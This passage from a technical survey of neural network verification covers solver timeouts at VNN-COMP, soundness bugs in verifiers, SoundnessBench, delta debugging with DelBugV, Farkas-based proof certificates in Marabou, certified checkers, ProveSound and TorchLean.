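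Their ideal is a single language for training, specification and proof, with types that can express properties such as robustness. They admit that this would be hard to build and harder to get people to use. For the near future, they recommend keeping the existing tools and defining formally what each one accepts and guarantees. VNN-LIB 2.0 follows this second plan.

The VNN-COMP 2026 report contains evidence for the opposite view, that the solvers are too slow. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, took six image classifiers trained to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, and the worst network had a timeout rate of 14%. Kaulen calls complete verification a major computational bottleneck, since there is little point in training a network to be provably robust if the proof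 takes too long to compute. A better specification language would not help here, because local robustness is already easy to state.

Some failures in CAISAR's experiments came from slow solvers, and others came from the connections between tools. CAISAR's language could express the comparison of two networks, but every solver timed out on it. The connections caused nnenum's crashes, Marabou's missing operation and probably Maraboupy's false counterexamples, so faster solvers would not have prevented them. The language can also affect speed, as the `equal-to` declaration is meant to do.

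Which problem matters more therefore depends on the network. For ACAS Xu, the best solvers are already fast enough for the standard properties. Better languages could address the remaining doubts, which concern units, rounding and the control loop around the network. For image classifiers, the solver often runs out of time on a property that takes one line to write. Neither faster solvers nor better languages can provide a formal definition of a category such as "cat", and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to vision and language for this reason.

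## Checking the verifier itself

A verifier may contain bugs, so its verdict can be wrong even if the user states the property carefully. The user can detect a false counterexample by replaying it, but a false proof provides nothing to replay. ESBMC's faulty k-induction produced hundreds of false proofs before anyone noticed, and network verifiers have had similar errors.

Competitions catch only some verifier errors. The VNN-COMP organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem, so a tool that claims a violation must prove it, as Ladner and colleagues explain. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs of every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason to test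 verifiers on problems whose answers are known in advance. Other researchers prove parts of the verifier correct or make it record evidence for each proof.

### Hidden counterexamples

A test for false proofs needs a false property whose counterexamples are hard to find. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it finds a counterexample, the code that constructs proofs never runs. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the permitted region and repeatedly moves in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead.

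Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain counterexamples that this attack misses. For each network they generated ten random inputs with random labels. Near each input they chose a point close to a corner of the permitted box, where every coordinate differs from the original by at least 98% of the maximum. Training then had two goals:

- At the chosen point, a wrong class should beat the right one by 0.01. Ordinary training would keep widening this lead, which makes the point easier to find.
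- Everywhere else in the box, the network should resist attack. In each round, the researchers attacked the network and trained it on the points they found. Because the network tended to forget earlier attacks, they kept the last 300 for every input.

The goals conflict, so training did not always succeed. Afterwards the researchers attacked each box again, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second collection of attacks, and discarded every counterexample the attacks found. Of the 260 they had planted in 26 networks, 206 remained hidden. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point. Each network also had ten inputs with no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

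With a limit of 100 seconds per property, three verifiers wrongly reported some of the benchmark's false properties as proved. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for ten properties when splitting on neurons, all on networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29, on a tanh network and two vision transformers.

The pooling errors came from the library auto_LiRPA. Average pooling slides a window over an image and outputs the average of the values in it. The stride is how far the window moves each time. With a window of size 2 and a stride of 1, the list (a, b, c) gives (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2. auto_LiRPA assumed that the stride always equals the window size, and computed wrong bounds without warning when it did not. Two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both use auto_LiRPA, so their answers would have agreed despite the bug. The library's developers have fixed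 it. The exact cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi.

A verifier can make no errors on such a benchmark and still have bugs. PyRAT made no errors, but it also gave no definite verdict on any of the planted properties, so the test provides little evidence about its proofs. Zhou and colleagues kept their networks small partly because a tool's bugs can't be detected if it times out. The benchmark also can't reveal bugs in operations it doesn't contain.

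SoundnessBench has since become part of VNN-COMP, where it exposed the eight false proofs by NeuralSAT in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues state that every property in the competition version is false. That makes errors easy to count, but without the mixed set's protection, a team could tell its tool never to answer "proved" on this benchmark.

### Shrinking a failure to its cause

A false proof on a network with thousands of neurons gives a developer little idea of where the verifier's bug is. In *DelBugV*, Elsaleh and Katz (2023) adapted delta debugging, a software engineering technique that repeatedly simplifies an input as long as it still triggers the failure. DelBugV takes a faulty verifier, a second verifier as a reference, and a problem on which they disagree. It shrinks the network, reruns both verifiers, and keeps the change if they still disagree.

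DelBugV's main simplification removes a layer of ReLUs. It uses a counterexample from one of the two verifiers and fixes each ReLU in the layer to the state it has at that input. This leaves two consecutive affine layers, which the tool merges into one. In the small network with the false property y ≤ 1.5, both ReLUs are on at the counterexample (1, 0), so the network shrinks to y = 2·x1, which still outputs 2 at that input. If the faulty verifier still reports that y ≤ 1.5 holds for this version, the bug cannot be in its treatment of ReLUs, because none are left.

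Elsaleh and Katz tried the tool on four verifiers that had given suspicious answers at VNN-COMP 2021: Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. It shrank the networks that triggered errors by 96.8% on average. The reference verifier could itself start to fail on a simplified network, so they suggest using several that must agree with each other. No reference is needed when a verifier returns an invalid counterexample, because running the network on it exposes the error. The tool can only be used after someone has found a failure.

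### A contradiction as a list of multipliers

Tests can only sample a verifier's behaviour. A proof certificate supports one particular verdict with evidence that a much simpler program can check. When the verdict is a counterexample, the evidence is the input itself, but a verdict that the property holds needs evidence that no input violates it.

The basic case is a set of linear conditions with no solution, for example

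x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and 2·x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 3.

Multiplying the first condition by 2 gives 2·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 2. Together with the second condition, this implies 3 ≤ 2, which is false. The multipliers 2 and 1 are therefore a proof that the conditions contradict each other. Anyone can check it with a few multiplications and additions, without knowing how the solver found the multipliers.

Farkas' lemma, a theorem from the theory of linear programming, guarantees that such a list always exists. Suppose the conditions are a_i · x ≤ b_i. They have no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 with

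Σ λ_i·a_i = 0 and Σ λ_i·b_i < 0.

The first equation makes all the variables cancel, and the second leaves a statement of the form "0 is at most a negative number".

A network also contains nonlinear ReLUs, so its certificate needs one such list of multipliers for every case in the search. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added these certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The verifier records its search as a tree. Each branch point is a case split on one ReLU, and each leaf contains a list with one multiplier per equation.

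For the property y ≤ 2.5 of the small network, the certificate could have three end points. The negated property gives y ≥ 2.5 (allowing equality does no harm), and the inputs are at most 1. The multipliers select which equations to add up, and here all of them are 0 or 1:

| Case | Sum of the selected equations | Largest value the left side can take |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off | h1 + h2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
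| h1 on, h2 on | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 + h2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In each case, the left side would have to be 0 but is always negative, so no counterexample exists.

The first row relies on h2 being at most 2, which follows from how a ReLU behaves and not from adding equations. The ReLU's input, x1 − x2, is at most 2, so its output is too. Marabou records such a step as a lemma, together with the rule that justifies it. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

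To check the whole certificate, the checker starts at the top of the tree and confirms that the problem there matches the original query. At each branch point, it confirms that the two branches are the on and off states of one ReLU, so that no case is missing. It checks every lemma against the list of rules, and at each leaf it adds up the equations and checks that the result is a contradiction. The checker never has to choose a ReLU to split on or solve a linear program. It also doesn't need division, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

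### What certificates cost

A verifier can tighten thousands of bounds during a search, and storing a justification for each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues have Marabou keep only two lists of multipliers per variable, one each for the current lower and upper bounds. When a bound improves, Marabou rewrites that bound's list in terms of the bounds that hold at the start of the current case.

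"Neural Network Verification with Proof Production" tests a method that makes the verifier Marabou produce a certificate for each property it reports as true. The tests covered four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou reported 113 of the 180 as true. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the problems. Of the 1.46 million end points in the proof trees, 77 failed the check. The SMT solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic, then proved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, but rounding had probably made some of the multipliers in its certificates inaccurate. The paper suggests deliberately combining the two kinds of solver, using a fast verifier for most of the work and a precise one for the few cases where rounding errors cause the check to fail.

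The 5.7% figure understates the overhead because the researchers had to switch off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce justifications. According to *Marabou 2.0*, a 2024 description of the tool, proof production still works with only a subset of Marabou's features. In the 2022 experiments, a preprocessing step also ran before certificate production began, so users still had to trust it.

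Certificates can also be very large, because the tree may have exponentially many end points. Isac and colleagues note that if every true property had a short certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which is an open question and may well be false. In practice, certificates contain a lot of unnecessary material. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backwards from the end points, mark the lemmas that the contradictions use, and delete the rest. If Marabou had also recorded the lemma that h1 is at most 2 in the example, this method would delete it because no row of the table uses it. On several benchmarks, their best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

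Merging neurons, as CORA does, could shrink certificates further, but proving a property of the merged network does not by itself prove it for the original. Elboher and colleagues therefore split the certificate into two parts. The first, which Marabou can already produce, shows that the property holds for the merged network. The second shows that the merged network covers every output of the original. In the earlier example, where three neurons with outputs between 0.9 and 1 became the interval [1.7, 2.1], the second part has to justify each neuron's range and the arithmetic used to get from those ranges to the interval. Their method produces certificates only after an ordinary run has proved the property, which avoids building them for failed attempts. They have described the method for Marabou and CORA but left the implementation and measurements for later.

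Most of the fastest tools use bound propagation instead of Marabou's simplex method. Two proposals from December 2025 describe a format that would not depend on the solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has the solver export its multipliers as exact fractions, and proves that a contradiction in d variables needs at most d + 1 of them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check a list of multipliers grows linearly with the number of non-zero entries and the length of the fractions. The format could in principle suit α,β-CROWN, because the multipliers it tunes also combine linear conditions, and any valid choice gives a correct bound. The second proposal gives worked examples and explicitly makes no claims about performance.

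### A checker with its own proof

The 2022 checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could have had the same kinds of bugs as the verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote it in Imandra, an industrial system that uses the same language for programs and for proofs about them. Imandra uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect the check.

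The researchers proved in Imandra that if a list of multipliers passes the check, the linear conditions have no solution. They also proved that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that each of Marabou's eight lemma rules is correct. They have not yet combined these results into one theorem stating that whenever the checker accepts a complete tree, the network has no counterexample.

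The exact checker is slow. On 90 true properties of a robot navigation network, it took about 106 seconds on average, while the C++ checker took 0.05 seconds. Marabou had solved each problem in less than a second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the checkers to data structures chosen to make proofs easy, and they expect faster structures to help.

Even with a perfect checker, a user has to trust Imandra and the program that turned the ONNX file into equations. The certificate also applies to real-number arithmetic, so the checker would not detect the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built.

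### Proving the bound rules for every network

Proving once that a verification method can never produce a false proof is an alternative to checking a certificate for every verdict. Singh and colleagues do this with ProveSound, the companion tool that checks bound rules written in ConstraintFlow.

The rules are hard to check because they must work for every network. A check on one architecture doesn't cover another. Connecting every neuron to every other would describe all architectures at once, but the resulting formula would be far too large for a solver. Even a network of 10,000 neurons would need about 100 million connections.

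ProveSound replaces the network with a symbolic one, which contains only the neurons that a rule can refer to. Their values, weights and bounds are all unknowns. The tool assumes that the bounds are correct before the rule applies, and asks an SMT solver whether they can be wrong afterwards. For the upper bound of a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the question is whether any numbers satisfy

l ≤ x ≤ u and ReLU(x) > u(x − l)/(u − l).

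No values of l, u and x violate the bound, because the line on the right never falls below the ReLU's graph between l and u. For the faulty bound in the ACT example, which lacks the constant term, the solver could return l = −2, u = 2 and x = 1 as a violation without running any network. Once every rule passes, correctness carries over from one layer to the next. Singh and colleagues report that this covers networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters.

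Back-substitution takes a fixed number of steps on a given network, but a proof for all networks has to handle any number. The specification of DeepPoly therefore includes the condition e ≤ n, meaning that the expression e stays a lower bound on the neuron n after every substitution. This condition is a loop invariant, the classical method for proving properties of loops. The analyser needs one because, unlike a feed-forward network, it contains an unbounded loop.

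ProveSound checks the mathematics but not the implementation. Libraries such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN are large programs, and Singh and colleagues consider them unsuited to direct verification because of features such as pointer arithmetic. Checking the mathematics would not have found the pooling bug, because the rule for averages was correct but the code applied it to the wrong windows. Generating the code from the checked rules, as Neuton does, avoids such mistakes in hand-written code but requires trusting the compiler as well.

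### One definition of the network in Lean

Many errors arise when two tools define the same operation differently. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to remove these mismatches by putting the whole workflow into Lean, a proof assistant with a small core that checks every proof. The team includes Huan Zhang, who leads the development of α,β-CROWN.

TorchLean looks much like PyTorch, but it translates each network into a graph in which every operation has a mathematical definition. The same graph can compute with different kinds of values. With real numbers, the small network maps (1, 0) to 2. With intervals, it maps the square of permitted inputs to [0, 4]. With 32-bit numbers, the result includes rounding. Because all three use the same graph, users cannot accidentally compute a bound for one network and run another. The size of every array is part of its type, so Lean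 rejects programs that combine arrays of incompatible shapes, and users must state any automatic resizing explicitly.

George and colleagues prove that their implementation of backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, is correct for any graph of supported operations whose individual derivatives are correct. They also prove, at the level of definitions, that FlashAttention, a fast method for a central operation in language models, gives the same result as the standard formula. For verification, TorchLean implements interval and CROWN-style bounds and can check a certificate from an outside tool against the graph.

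These proofs do not cover the programs that perform the heavy computation on graphics processors. Lean treats those programs as external components with unverified results, as it does PyTorch and the outside library that bounds functions such as exp. If someone imports a network from another format, the proof covers the imported graph, which may differ from the original. George and colleagues mark each of these boundaries in the code, so readers can at least see what a theorem depends on.

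### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, George Necula proposed that a program should come with a proof of its safety, which the recipient checks before running the program. The recipient then doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) applies this idea to programs that contain a neural network, using the same three lemmas as Vehicle.

In the example, one car follows another. If the car approaches at speed v and can brake with deceleration B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. At 20 metres per second and B = 5, that is 40 metres. The network must therefore brake with a deceleration of at least B whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B), and a separate proof about the motion of the cars shows that the gap then never closes. A network verifier can check the braking condition, but the proof about motion involves differential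 equations and needs a specialised prover such as KeYmaera X.

Komendantskaya notes that, at the time of the paper, Vehicle connected only to Marabou and Agda, neither of which suits differential equations or probabilities. Certificates exist for few verifiers, and newer tools that give probabilistic guarantees would need certificates based on formalised probability theory. Komendantskaya also finds no satisfactory logic for turning every specification into a training objective. Such a logic replaces true and false with numbers, but the known versions that reliably handle "for every" do not work well with gradient-based training.

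### Witnesses and verified compilers

Developers have used two methods to make software tools trustworthy. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program. SAT and SMT solvers instead produce a proof with each answer. Desmartin and colleagues knew of no SMT solver that had been fully verified in a proof assistant, and they consider a mature network verifier too complex for this as well. Network verifiers also change quickly, and each new technique would require a new proof of the tool, while a small proof checker can stay the same.

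SV-COMP witnesses resemble certificates but are harder to check. A witness for a correct program typically contains loop invariants, which the validator has to prove again with its own solver. A certificate for a feed-forward network contains no invariants and can be checked using only arithmetic, but it is long because it has to list every case.

VNN-COMP requires neither a witness nor a certificate for a "proved" verdict.
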